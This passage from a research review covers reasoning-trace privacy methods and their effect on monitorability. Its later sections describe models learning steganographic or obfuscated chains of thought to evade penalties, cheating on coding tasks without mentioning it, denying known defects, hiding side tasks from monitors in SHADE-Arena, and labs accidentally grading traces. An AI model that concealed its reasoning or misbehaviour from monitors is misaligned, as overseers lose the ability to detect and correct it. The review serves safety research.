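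On the token measure, fine-tuning beat the long prompt in all four models with usable figures. The claim that stronger models do better with prompts comes from the privacy scores GPT-4o-mini assigned, which favoured prompting for GPT-OSS-20B, Phi-4 and QwQ. With five models and two measures that disagree, it is too early to treat the claim as a general rule.

The fine-tuned models also received a short prompt telling them never to reveal PII, so some of the improvement may come from the prompt. The fine-tuning examples could also teach a model to refuse whenever it sees an address. This would keep its traces clean but fail people who are entitled to the information. An ambulance crew may need a patient's address, for example, even if a stranger should not have it.

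### Fine-tuning on general instructions

In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) treated trace leaks as a problem of controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about the content and form of its trace. They reasoned that a model that learned to follow such instructions in general would also follow one about privacy, so they used no privacy examples.

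The training data came from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to simple maths problems. Another model rewrote the traces to fit a given instruction, such as to use bullet points, reason by elimination, or write in the voice of Albert Einstein. The smallest training set had 1,000 examples with instructions about the trace. Larger sets added instructions about the answer, or about both.

Models that learned to follow instructions well in the trace became worse at following them in the answer. The researchers therefore trained one adapter for the trace and another for the answer, in a method they call Staged Decoding. The software swaps the adapters when the model reaches the end-of-trace marker. In a timing test, the swap added 13.4 milliseconds, or 0.1% of the total time.

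The experiments tested six models on two privacy benchmarks. In PasswordEval, the system prompt contains a secret and the password that unlocks it. The model may reveal the secret only in its answer, and only to a user who gives the correct password. It must never write the password in the trace or the answer. PEEP consists of 2,062 real chatbot conversations with the private details marked, and the model must not repeat those details in the trace or the answer. In both tests, software searched for exact matches.

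Qwen3 14B shows both the benefit and the cost. Its overall PasswordEval score matches an average of three rates, because the test checks the trace for both the password and the secret but checks the answer only for the password:

overall privacy = (2 × trace privacy + answer privacy) / 3

Before training, the model kept 99.9% of the checked items out of its answers but only 11.8% out of its traces. After training, trace privacy rose to 90.0% and answer privacy slipped to 99.2%. The overall score, which gives trace privacy twice the weight of answer privacy, rose from about 41 to 93. The model also became more useful on this test, giving the secret to users with the correct password in 83% of cases instead of 73%. But its accuracy on a separate set of maths problems fell from 45% to 28%.

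| Model | PasswordEval privacy | PEEP privacy | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 42 → 23 | 35 → 43 | 28% → 15% |
| Qwen3 4B | 41 → 54 | 46 → 67 | 41% → 22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41 → 85 | 52 → 66 | 41% → 23% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41 → 93 | 56 → 88 | 45% → 28% |
| Phi 4 3.8B | 27 → 52 | 40 → 74 | 35% → 20% |
| Phi 4 14B | 74 → 90 | 48 → 77 | 41% → 26% |

The smallest model got worse on PasswordEval, mainly because the privacy of its answers fell from 74% to 23%. Puerto and colleagues suggest that a small model trained on few examples handles the swap between adapters poorly. But the model's answers leaked just as much when it used the trace adapter throughout, so the swap can't be the whole explanation.

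Every model's maths accuracy fell by 14 to 19 points. The trace adapter seems to be responsible, since Qwen3 14B scored 46% with the answer adapter alone. It may have learned too narrowly from a small set of easy problems, so more varied training data might recover some of the loss. The researchers also point to earlier studies that found a trade-off between reasoning and obedience. An operator could hardly accept this loss in an assistant that calculates drug doses, but it might matter little in one that books restaurants.

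Another drawback is that the answers of five of the six models became less private on PEEP after training, which is easy to miss in the overall scores. Phi 4 14B kept private details out of 97% of its answers before training and 82% afterwards, while its trace score rose from almost zero to 72%. Other people are more likely to see an answer than a trace, so this could leave users worse off if nobody reads their traces.

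Traces with less private data should also give an attacker less to steal. Puerto and colleagues tested this with Green and colleagues' trace-extraction instruction. Staged Decoding clearly improved answer privacy in three of the six models, but the average gain was only 3.5 points.

For comparison, they ran a version of RANA that was given every private value in advance. It raised Qwen3 14B's PasswordEval privacy to 100 but cut its utility to 65%, compared with 83% for the fine-tuned model. On PEEP, perfect redaction changed the models' utility by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. So in ordinary conversations, a model can usually answer just as well from a redacted trace.

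That result matters for data minimisation because it weakens the argument that private details must stay in the trace for the model to work well. But RANA lets the model reason with the real values first, so the result doesn't show that the model could have reasoned without them, only that they aren't needed in the finished trace.

### Unlearning data held in the weights

None of these methods removes data that a model memorised during training, such as a private person's address from a web page. Unlearning is meant to do that.

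In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) showed that a model can seem to have forgotten a fact while still writing it in its trace. They trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the material. They separately scored forgetting in the answer and in the trace, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

One method trained the model to answer "I don't know" but didn't train its trace. When the researchers used it to remove 1% of the material, the model scored 0.92 for forgetting in the answer and 0.08 in the trace. Anyone with access to the trace would still have seen the fact that the answer withheld.

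Training the trace as well gave more balanced results. A method called Reasoned IDK trained the model to write traces in which it reasons about the question, expresses doubt and ends without an answer. The method scored 0.68 for the answer and 0.53 for the trace, but the model's general usefulness was lower, at 0.60 compared with 0.68 for the answer-only method. It also became less effective as the amount to forget increased, with a trace score of only 0.18 when the model had to forget 10% of the material.

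Yoon and colleagues also found that forgotten facts could return when they made the model skip its reasoning or keep it very short. One version appeared to have forgotten all the facts when it reasoned normally, but produced many of them with reasoning turned off. Checking whether unlearning has worked therefore requires testing the model both with and without reasoning.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, found a smaller gap between answers and traces, though they studied hazardous knowledge, such as facts about dangerous viruses, rather than personal data. An existing unlearning method called RMU reduced the share of traces that revealed relevant knowledge from 72.5% to 19.7% in an 8-billion-parameter model.

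RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the material it should forget and tries to preserve everything else. Wang and colleagues' own method, R²MU, adds two terms to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = L_RMU + α L_unthink + β L_CoT

The term L_unthink also scrambles the model's reasoning about the forbidden material. L_CoT keeps the model's reasoning about maths problems close to the original, and α and β set the strength of each term. R²MU cut trace leakage to 1.0%. Without L_CoT, the model scored zero on all three reasoning benchmarks. With it, average reasoning accuracy was 52.6%, almost the same as before, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 53% to 46%.

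Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, later found a serious side effect when they applied R²MU to the invented authors. The model's reasoning collapsed on 95% to 100% of questions about the forgotten ones. It repeated fragments, never ended its trace and gave no answer. The good benchmark results are consistent with this because they came from questions unrelated to the forgotten material. But a person who tests whether a company has removed their data will ask about that material, and gibberish in response would reveal that something was being hidden.

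Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, argue that such failures occur because earlier methods penalise the forbidden text without teaching the model what to write instead. The model may then invent a false fact, which could be worse for the person than silence. GUARD, published in September 2026, supplies the replacement in three steps:

1. The researchers collect traces in which the model discloses the fact, and a stronger model rewrites each one so that it turns towards uncertainty and ends in a refusal.
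2. They freeze the model's weights and train a short series of artificial tokens that, when added to the prompt, lead the model to write in this way.
3. They train the model to behave the same way without those tokens.

GUARD also measures how natural the replacement is. Software gives a response a score of zero if it repeats itself badly or never ends its trace, and a language model checks the remaining responses for fluency and made-up facts. Yan and colleagues report fewer disclosures and better preserved reasoning than with competing methods in two DeepSeek models.

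REDaCT, from October 2026, doesn't change the model's weights. A small classifier checks the trace sentence by sentence. Suppose a user asks who wrote the novel *Crimson Horizon*, and the trace names the author the model is supposed to forget. REDaCT cuts the trace just before that sentence, inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards a refusal, and has the model rewrite the rest. It repeats this until the classifier finds no more leaks or it reaches a set limit. Maccoby and Wang report complete forgetting in the answers, almost complete forgetting in the traces, and no collapse.

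Adding REDaCT to a running service is easier than retraining the model, but REDaCT only hides the data, which stays in the weights. Anyone who obtains the model's files can run the model without the classifier. A company would struggle to present this as erasure under data protection law. It would also have to discard the rejected drafts, because they contain the sentences the classifier flagged.

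### Gains, costs and access

The studies used different models, tests and measures, so the figures in this table can't be used to rank the methods. The table also leaves out how each method affects the trace's usefulness to a monitor.

| Method | Effect on private data | Cost | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy prompt | Privacy score up 6 to 20 points in Das and colleagues' test, but little compliance in the booking and records tests | Up to 2.4 points of utility | Anyone who writes the prompt, including customers of closed models |
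| Rewriting the request first (PAPILLON) | PII leakage down to 7.5% | 85.5% response quality | Anyone who can run a small local model |
| Redacting the trace (RANA) | Removes the values the detector finds; answer privacy up 3.1 points | 8.1 points of utility on average | Whoever runs the model |
| Steering activations (SALT) | Share of leaking traces down 2 to 13 points | From a loss of 5 points of utility to a gain of 3 | Whoever runs the model and can change its activations |
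| Fine-tuning on clean traces (PII-CoT-Bench) | PII down to between 0.06% and 1.5% of trace tokens in four models | Up to 3.3 points of utility | Whoever can train the model |
| Fine-tuning on general instructions (Staged Decoding) | PasswordEval privacy up 13 to 52 points in five models, down 20 in the smallest | 14 to 19 points of maths accuracy; often leakier answers on PEEP | Whoever can train the model and swap adapters |
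| Unlearning with R²MU | Trace leakage down from 72% to 1% for hazardous knowledge | 7 points of general knowledge; collapse on forgotten topics | Whoever can train the model |
| Unlearning with GUARD | Fewer disclosures, with a coherent refusal in their place | Retraining, and a stronger model to rewrite the examples | Whoever can train the model |
| Filtering with REDaCT | Almost complete forgetting in the trace | Data stays in the weights; extra text to generate | Whoever runs the model |

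## Training experiments on faithfulness and monitorability

Fine-tuning can remove most of the private data from a trace. But a monitor needs the trace to show why the model acted as it did, and the trace may no longer show this, depending on what the model has learned to leave out.

### Values and reasons

Suppose Daniel Okafor applies for a loan, and the bank's AI agent finds payments to a multiple sclerosis clinic in his account. He earns enough to repay the loan, but the agent rejects him because of his illness. It could write any of these traces:

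| Trace | Protects the diagnosis | Keeps the evidence of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| "He has multiple sclerosis and may stop working. Reject." | No | Yes |
| "He has [diagnosis] and may stop working. Reject." | Yes | Yes |
| "His future income is uncertain. Reject." | Yes | No |

The placeholder hides only the name of the disease, while the trace about uncertain income also hides the reason for the decision, yet both would get a perfect score on a leak test. An auditor who read "[diagnosis]" could stop the agent from rejecting people who are ill, but an auditor who read only about uncertain income would see ordinary caution.

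The placeholder still reveals that Okafor has some medical condition, so the bank might replace his name as well. A vaguer label like [personal detail] would reveal less, but the auditor needs to know whether the agent objected to an illness or an unpaid debt.

Training that penalises private data doesn't necessarily favour placeholders over omission. If the detector flags only the names of diseases, the model can avoid the penalty either by writing "[diagnosis]" or by never mentioning health. If it flags any mention of health, the placeholder is penalised too, so the model has to leave health out altogether.

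### Penalties on the content of traces

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, studied what happens when developers penalise particular words in a trace. They used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = task reward − trace penalty

The model earned a task reward for answering correctly, and software subtracted a penalty when the reasoning trace contained forbidden strings. The researchers chose these strings because the model normally needed them for its reasoning.

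In one task, a small Qwen model multiplied two numbers. The researchers first banned a single multiplication sign, then a short list of related terms, and finally about 70 terms. Each time, the model expressed multiplication in a way that wasn't banned.

In another task, the model had to track which side of a coin was facing up after a series of flips, without naming the sides. In one of three training runs, it learned to write other letters instead. To check whether it was using those letters to reason, the researchers started its trace with the same letter regardless of the coin's state. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model was therefore still reasoning through its trace, using symbols that the software didn't detect.

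The task closest to a privacy rule used short stories. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what the characters believed, and the researchers penalised it for writing the characters' names. The model wrote fewer names and referred to the characters in other ways, such as by nicknames, while its answers remained about as accurate. It also used these substitutes for names that had never appeared in its training stories.

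This is partly good news for privacy, because a nickname works much like a placeholder and a reader can still follow who believed what. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) point out in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that the reasoning in the experiments by Skaf and colleagues stayed legible. But a model can learn to evade a detector without protecting anyone. If the bank penalised the words "multiple sclerosis", the agent might learn to write "MS". A leak count based on exact matches would fall to zero, although anyone who read the trace would still learn the diagnosis.

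Skaf and colleagues warn that even a penalty on something trivial, such as swearing, could teach a model a broader ability to avoid monitors, which it might then use to conceal serious misbehaviour. They didn't test whether this happens. In their experiments, the avoidance spread only from some names to others, in a small model monitored by software that only matched strings. The warning is a reason to test a privacy penalty for side effects, but it doesn't show that such penalties will teach models to deceive.

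Developers can also have a second model judge the trace, which puts pressure on its meaning as well as its wording. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) describes training a model on coding tasks in which it could earn reward by cheating. The researchers rewarded the model both for its results and for traces that passed a monitor's check. The model learned to keep cheating without writing about it. Schulz and colleagues note that the experiment didn't show that the missing text had been necessary for the cheating. The model may have dropped text that it didn't need, but a monitor would lose the evidence either way.

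A privacy penalty targets personal details rather than misbehaviour, but the two overlap when a personal detail is the evidence of misbehaviour. Suppose the bank told a judge to mark down any trace that discussed an applicant's health. The loan agent would then score higher by writing about uncertain income, even if it went on rejecting people who were ill. It would be safer for the judge to penalise only the actual diagnosis and accept a placeholder such as "[diagnosis]". The judge would have to do this reliably, because if it sometimes penalised placeholders too, the agent could still avoid all penalties by never mentioning health.

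### Supervised training

Supervised fine-tuning involves no penalty, since the model only imitates examples. Puerto and colleagues chose it for their privacy experiments partly for this reason. They were concerned that constraining the trace during reinforcement learning could harm monitorability, and they considered it an open question how much pressure a trace can take before that happens. They measured privacy, instruction following and task performance, but not monitorability.

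Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, found that supervised training for more controllable traces reduced average monitorability from 0.94 to 0.68 on the g-mean² scale, even though the models weren't instructed to hide anything. Choosing supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't remove the risk to monitorability. We can't infer from this result how much monitorability Puerto and colleagues' models lost, if any, because the two studies used different models and training data.

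The choice of training examples probably matters a great deal. Das and colleagues' example of a clean trace omits the patient's address but still identifies it as protected information, which preserves the reason for the refusal. But if private facts never influence a decision in the training examples, a model could learn to leave such facts out of its explanations. A developer could counter this by including traces whose reasoning relies on a placeholder, such as "The patient takes [medication], so I should not recommend this painkiller."

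### How well models control their traces

Models have often ignored privacy instructions in their traces because they had little control over what they wrote there. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, that weakness also helps oversight. OpenAI combined questions from existing benchmarks with instructions about the trace, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. The 13 models it tested in early 2026 complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

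Compliance fell when models reasoned for longer. In one small model, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI considered this good news because a model that can't keep a word out of its trace may also be unable to keep out a harmful plan. But it is a problem for a hospital that wants to keep diagnoses out of its assistant's traces.

OpenAI's newer models have much more control over their reasoning traces. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Thinking complied with 1.7% of instructions about their traces, GPT-5.6 Sol with 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra with 60.9%. In one example, when told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still answered correctly. A model with this much control might also obey a privacy instruction that older models ignored, but no published leak test covers Astra's traces.

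A single score for control combines several skills. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, tested twelve models on eight instructions of three kinds:

| Kind of instruction | Examples | Typical link with monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| Add something | Number each sentence | Higher |
| Change the style | Write in Spanish or in capitals | Higher |
| Leave something out | Avoid a given word, avoid the first person | Often lower |

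Models that were good at adding things also tended to be good at changing style, with an average correlation of 0.61 among those six tasks. The correlation between those tasks and the two that involved leaving something out averaged −0.29, so a model's skill at writing in capitals is a poor predictor of whether it can keep a diagnosis out of its trace.

Following a privacy instruction means leaving something out, a skill that often went with lower monitorability. This is weak evidence that privacy training could reduce monitorability, because it comes from two tasks and a correlation across twelve models, which may differ in many other ways. Writing a placeholder also involves adding a label, so training a model to write "[diagnosis]" might affect monitorability differently from training it to avoid the subject.

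Van Deventer and colleagues also found that part of the difficulty lies in how a trace begins. Two of the models started almost every trace with "Okay", whatever the instruction said. When the researchers began the trace with a few words that followed the instruction, the models often continued in the same way, but this did little to help them avoid a given word. An example in the prompt generally helped more with leaving things out.

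Adding an example of a clean trace to a privacy prompt may not be enough to prevent leaks. Puerto and colleagues included an example in their privacy tests, and before training, Qwen3 14B still leaked most of the protected items in its traces.

### Hidden reasoning

If a task requires a long calculation, a model can hide the calculation only by disguising it in its trace as text about something else, because the model would fail the task if it left the calculation out. Schulz and colleagues studied how easily models learn to do this. They tested models' visible answers instead of their traces, so that a lack of control over the trace wouldn't affect the results.

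With reinforcement learning, a Qwen model quickly learned to hide numbers it had been given and to do a calculation in an obvious code. When it had to disguise the calculation, its accuracy stalled at 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Supervised training sometimes taught models to disguise a calculation, but it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as teaching them to hide given numbers. For several combinations of model and task, it never worked within the researchers' training budget.

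The exception was a packing puzzle whose solution involves many arbitrary choices, which made it unusually easy for the models to hide information. Models learned disguised reasoning on this puzzle under every method, so current models are capable of learning it. It hasn't appeared in ordinary use so far. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company has seen no evidence that Astra conceals its reasoning in seemingly unrelated text.

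These findings are reassuring about complicated misbehaviour, such as a long attack on a computer network. Yong and colleagues likewise found that hidden objectives were easier to detect when they required extended reasoning. The loan agent's misbehaviour is much simpler, because rejecting Okafor for being ill takes a single step, which a model can take without writing anything down. Discrimination is therefore among the kinds of misbehaviour most easily left out of a trace, and health, religion and ethnicity are among the subjects that a privacy rule is most likely to remove from it.

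### Training traces to reveal more

Training can also make traces more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) did this by rewarding traces that help predict the model's output. Their measure was conditional mutual information, I(O; Z | X), where X is the prompt, Z the trace and O the output. It is the amount by which the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already seen the prompt.

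For each prompt, the model writes n traces, each followed by an output. The reward for trace i is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(o_i | x, zₖ))]

Here π(o_i | x, z_i) is the probability that the model gives output o_i after prompt x and trace z_i, and |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens. The second term uses the average probability of o_i across all n traces.

Suppose the loan agent writes four traces for one application, and the first leads to a rejection. After that trace, the probability of this rejection is 0.9. After the other three, it would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The average is 0.45, so the part in brackets is log(0.9/0.45), or about 0.69. If the rejection were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because reading the first trace wouldn't help a monitor predict the decision.

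The researchers focused training on the least informative three-quarters of the traces. They also limited how far the model could change the outputs that follow a given trace, which makes it harder for the model to develop a private code. The method uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to evade a particular one.

They tested the method on models whose traces earlier training had made less informative. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks while evading a monitor. Another had learned to deny product defects to customers, from documents that also described a monitor and the threat of a shutdown. The last column below follows from the other two:

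| Misbehaviour | How often it occurred | Share the monitor caught | Undetected cases, as a share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on coding tasks | 86.3% → 26.6% | 1.4% → 37.4% | About 85% → 17% |
| Denying a known defect | 55.6% → 24.5% | 39.5% → 93.1% | About 34% → 2% |

There was much less cheating on coding tasks, but the monitor still missed most of what remained. False alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. A third model had lost monitorability because its developers rewarded short traces. The method recovered 56.3% of that loss on a set of difficult science questions and kept 80.2% of the reduction in trace length.

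The method also seems to have made some traces more faithful. In the coding tasks, the original model often described a general solution in its trace and then wrote a program that worked only for the known tests. After training, the trace more often described what the program did. But on safety benchmarks, the researchers found that the trace did not influence the answer more strongly than before.

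The method's most obvious privacy drawback is that it can lengthen traces, and longer traces tend to contain more private data. In the coding experiment, the average trace grew from 53 tokens to 237. Length alone didn't produce the benefit, since a model rewarded only for writing more reached a similar length, but the monitor caught just 3.9% of its cheating. On the safety benchmarks, the method made traces shorter, so more informative traces aren't always longer.

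The method might do little to expose the loan agent's discrimination. A trace that reads "His future income is uncertain. Reject." predicts a rejection just as well as one that mentions the diagnosis, so the reward gives the model no reason to reveal its real motive. But it also gives the model little reason to repeat the name of the disease, because the measure counts only what a trace adds to the prompt, which already contains the diagnosis. In principle, a developer could combine this method with placeholders.

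Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, targeted the model's reasons more directly. They built pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained an extra piece of information, such as a medical finding or a suggested answer. They then trained models to describe in their traces what role that information played. In two methods, the model learned from a copy of itself that had received extra guidance. In the third, the reward came from language models that judged the traces and answers. All three methods generally improved monitorability.

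The loan agent needs this habit of stating which facts affected a decision. Training it this way could also increase leaks, because the easiest way to explain the role of a medical finding is to name it. A developer could replace the private values in the training traces with placeholders. Fu and colleagues evaluated monitorability, not privacy, so their results don't show whether the benefit would remain after that change.

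### What placeholders do to faithfulness

A trace with placeholders can reveal the reason for a decision only if the model wrote its real reason there. Models don't always do this, even without privacy training. In Patient Opinion, one of OpenAI's tests on health questions, the researchers added a cue to the prompt that shifted Astra's answers. Astra's traces tended to give an explanation that seemed independent of the cue, but its final answers acknowledged the cue more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. An auditor should therefore compare the trace with the answer and shouldn't assume that the trace is always more candid.

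Traces can nevertheless have a strong effect on answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the traces of three open-weight models. For a request to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, for example, they inserted an instruction to avoid Einstein. Across 50 such requests, the expected item, such as Einstein, appeared in more than 99% of lists without the insertion but in only 7% to 44% of lists with it, depending on the model and the inserted sentence.

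The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. The models acknowledged the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of cases when it was hatred of humans, and in 14% to 71% when it sounded reasonable. Otherwise, they usually invented another explanation, such as a wish to represent more fields of science. A bank therefore can't rely on asking its agent later why it rejected someone if the bank has deleted the agent's traces.

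The researchers wrote the inserted sentences themselves, so the experiment is limited evidence of faithfulness. It shows that text in a trace can change an answer, but not that the traces models write on their own include everything that influenced the answer.

Placeholders limit what a faithful trace can reveal. Okafor's diagnosis is still in the prompt, so the agent can use it while writing only "[diagnosis]". An auditor would see that health affected the decision, but not whether the agent would also have rejected someone with asthma. If the bank gave each condition its own code and used the same codes for every applicant, the auditor could see whether the agent treated one condition more harshly than others without knowing which condition it was.

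Replacing numbers with placeholders causes a similar problem. If the trace reads "[income] is below [minimum income]", an auditor can't check whether that is true. Software with access to the original application could do the comparison and report only whether the agent got it right.

RANA replaces sensitive information with placeholders only after the model has written the trace, so a monitor could read the original first and the bank could store only the edited version. This does not train the model to reason differently. If a developer instead trains the model to leave sensitive information out of its traces, a monitor has no fuller version to read. Redacting afterward is therefore the safer choice for an operator that controls its own model, until researchers know more about the side effects of training.

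### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured monitorability before and after privacy training. A researcher could do so by taking an open-weight model and training three new versions of it:

- One learns to replace private values with placeholders and keep its reasons.
- One learns to leave out private facts and any reasons based on them.
- One learns from the same number of ordinary traces, with no privacy rule.

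The version trained on ordinary traces would show how much fine-tuning by itself changes monitorability. The original model and the three new versions would decide the same invented loan applications, once with a diagnosis in the file and once without. A monitor would read only the traces and judge whether the applicant's health had affected each decision.

The researcher couldn't simply count how many rejections the monitor flagged, because the model would have rejected some of those applicants anyway. Fu and colleagues offer a way to handle this. Let p₁ be the rejection rate when the file contains a diagnosis and p₀ the rate when it doesn't. At least the following share of the rejections in the diagnosis group happened because of the diagnosis:

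R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the monitor flags a share T of all rejections in that group, then the share of diagnosis-caused rejections it catches lies between these limits:

lower limit = max(0, (T + R − 1) / R)

upper limit = min(1, T / R)

Here are two invented results in which the monitor flags 70% of the rejections:

| Rejected with a diagnosis | Rejected without one | R | Share of diagnosis-caused rejections caught |
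|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 0.4 | Between 25% and 100% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.9 | Between 67% and 78% |

The result in the top row is almost useless, because the monitor could be missing most of the discrimination or none of it. The researcher should therefore use applicants with strong finances, whom the model would almost always accept if they were healthy.

The choice of limit can change the conclusion. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, a small model's score rose by 12 points after training when they used the upper limit and fell by 6 when they used the lower one. A study of privacy training should report both limits and how often the monitor wrongly flags fair decisions.

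The researcher should also redact the original model's traces with software and give them to the same monitor. If the monitor does as badly on these as on a privacy-trained model's traces, the missing values probably explain the loss. If it does well on the redacted traces but badly on the trained model's, the training probably removed reasons too. Comparing traces of similar length would help rule out the possibility that training merely shortened them.

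The researcher should also test the models on tasks that don't involve private data, such as coding tasks on which they can cheat. These tests would address Skaf and colleagues' warning that a model may apply a habit learned from a harmless rule to more serious matters. The researcher would need to repeat the experiment with reinforcement learning, since a penalty may have effects that imitation doesn't. If the placeholder version revealed its cheating as often as the original model did, developers would have good evidence that they can train for privacy and still monitor the model's reasoning. If it revealed its cheating less often, they would have a strong reason to avoid this training and redact the traces afterwards instead.

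## What laboratories have disclosed about training on reasoning traces

OpenAI and Anthropic have both trained released models with graders that had access to the models' traces, in most cases by accident. A grader is a program or language model that scores a model's work during reinforcement learning. If the grader has access to the trace, the model may learn to change what it writes there, as models did in the experiments with deliberate penalties. The disclosures are valuable because they concern commercial models at full scale, but neither company set up the exposure to measure its effects.

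### OpenAI's accidental grading

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded models' chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL), in a post titled *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. The company found the problem by scanning past training runs with a system it had built to detect when a grader has access to traces. It gave an early draft of the post to Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, which assessed the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

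The graders were language models that read and scored transcripts. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task. The accident also affected GPT-5.4 Instant.

To check whether seeing the trace had changed the scores, OpenAI first compared graders that could see it with graders that couldn't. These agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the trace but had slightly different prompts, so any effect of the trace was too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording the prompt.

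OpenAI then found that the models' scores on its monitorability tests stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, presumably without the fault, and found no effect on the score. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI also ran experiments to test how much grading it takes to change a trace. All but one graded the traces of more samples than the accidental grading had affected in any released model. The properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the trace sounded, did not change substantially.

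Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the accident probably did little damage. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He remained concerned about things that a model rarely mentions.

Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had revealed a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader had marked it down only in those cases. The model could have learned to stop mentioning the wish without changing its traces in any other way. Its monitorability score would have stayed the same, and the comparison of graders would have missed the effect. That comparison couldn't rule out even a 1% effect, because two graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time.

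In this scenario, the grader would have penalised the model in 0.1% of 1.5% of episodes, or 15 in a million. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Even so, the penalised episodes could contain about 150 million tokens if the whole run involved ten trillion, as the reviewer guessed it may have. He estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or something similarly worrying. OpenAI's staff told him that his scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

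His assessment also depends on trusting OpenAI. He thought the post would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspected the company of selecting favorable evidence. The amount of reinforcement learning matters a great deal for judging the risk, but it is a commercial secret.

### Anthropic's repeated exposures

Anthropic disclosed a larger exposure in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had given reward code access to traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and maths tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood applies the 8% figure to all three models, but Anthropic gives it only for Mythos Preview.

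Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier exposures, and Anthropic has since reported another:

| Claude models | Cause | Share of episodes exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid it | Redwood gives no figure |
| Opus 4.6 | A technical error | Under 0.01%, mostly near the end of training |
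| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | A separate technical error | About 8% for Mythos Preview |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Technical errors | At least 2.7% |

The bottom row comes from two disclosures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, mentioned only "a small fraction of episodes". The 2.7% figure is from the company's August risk report, according to a news item on the trading platform Webull.

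The 8% is better read as the share of episodes in which pressure on the trace was possible, because exposure doesn't always create pressure. If the reward code only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, the score is the same whatever the trace contains. But Anthropic says that preference models, which predict what people would rate highly, were also given some of the traces. A preference model could easily give a lower score to a trace that sounded rude or dishonest.

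Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but it considers some effect plausible on "secret-keeping", the ability to complete a task without mentioning it. In SHADE-Arena, one of Anthropic's tests, a model must carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long traces, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. The error probably doesn't explain all of this improvement, because Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error and didn't show the improvement. Mythos Preview is also a more capable model, and Anthropic has published no version of it trained without the error for comparison.

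Redwood Research was more critical of Anthropic's process than of the damage to any one model. It argued that someone who inspected the grader's input in 100 random episodes would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one. For the earlier Opus 4.6 error, that chance would have been at most 1%. Redwood also suggested an automatic test that alters only the trace and checks whether the score changes. It estimated that a reasonably reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

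Redwood acknowledged that it was speculating about Anthropic's internal procedures. It also noted that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on readable traces, so these mistakes may not reflect how careful the company is in areas it considers more important. That is fair, but a company that wants outsiders to rely on its traces as evidence needs to know how it trained them.

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of this pressure. OpenAI later disclosed that graders had seen the traces, which it learned only after building a detector. Experienced outsiders had been unable to tell this from the models' behaviour.

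### Why the accidents matter for privacy

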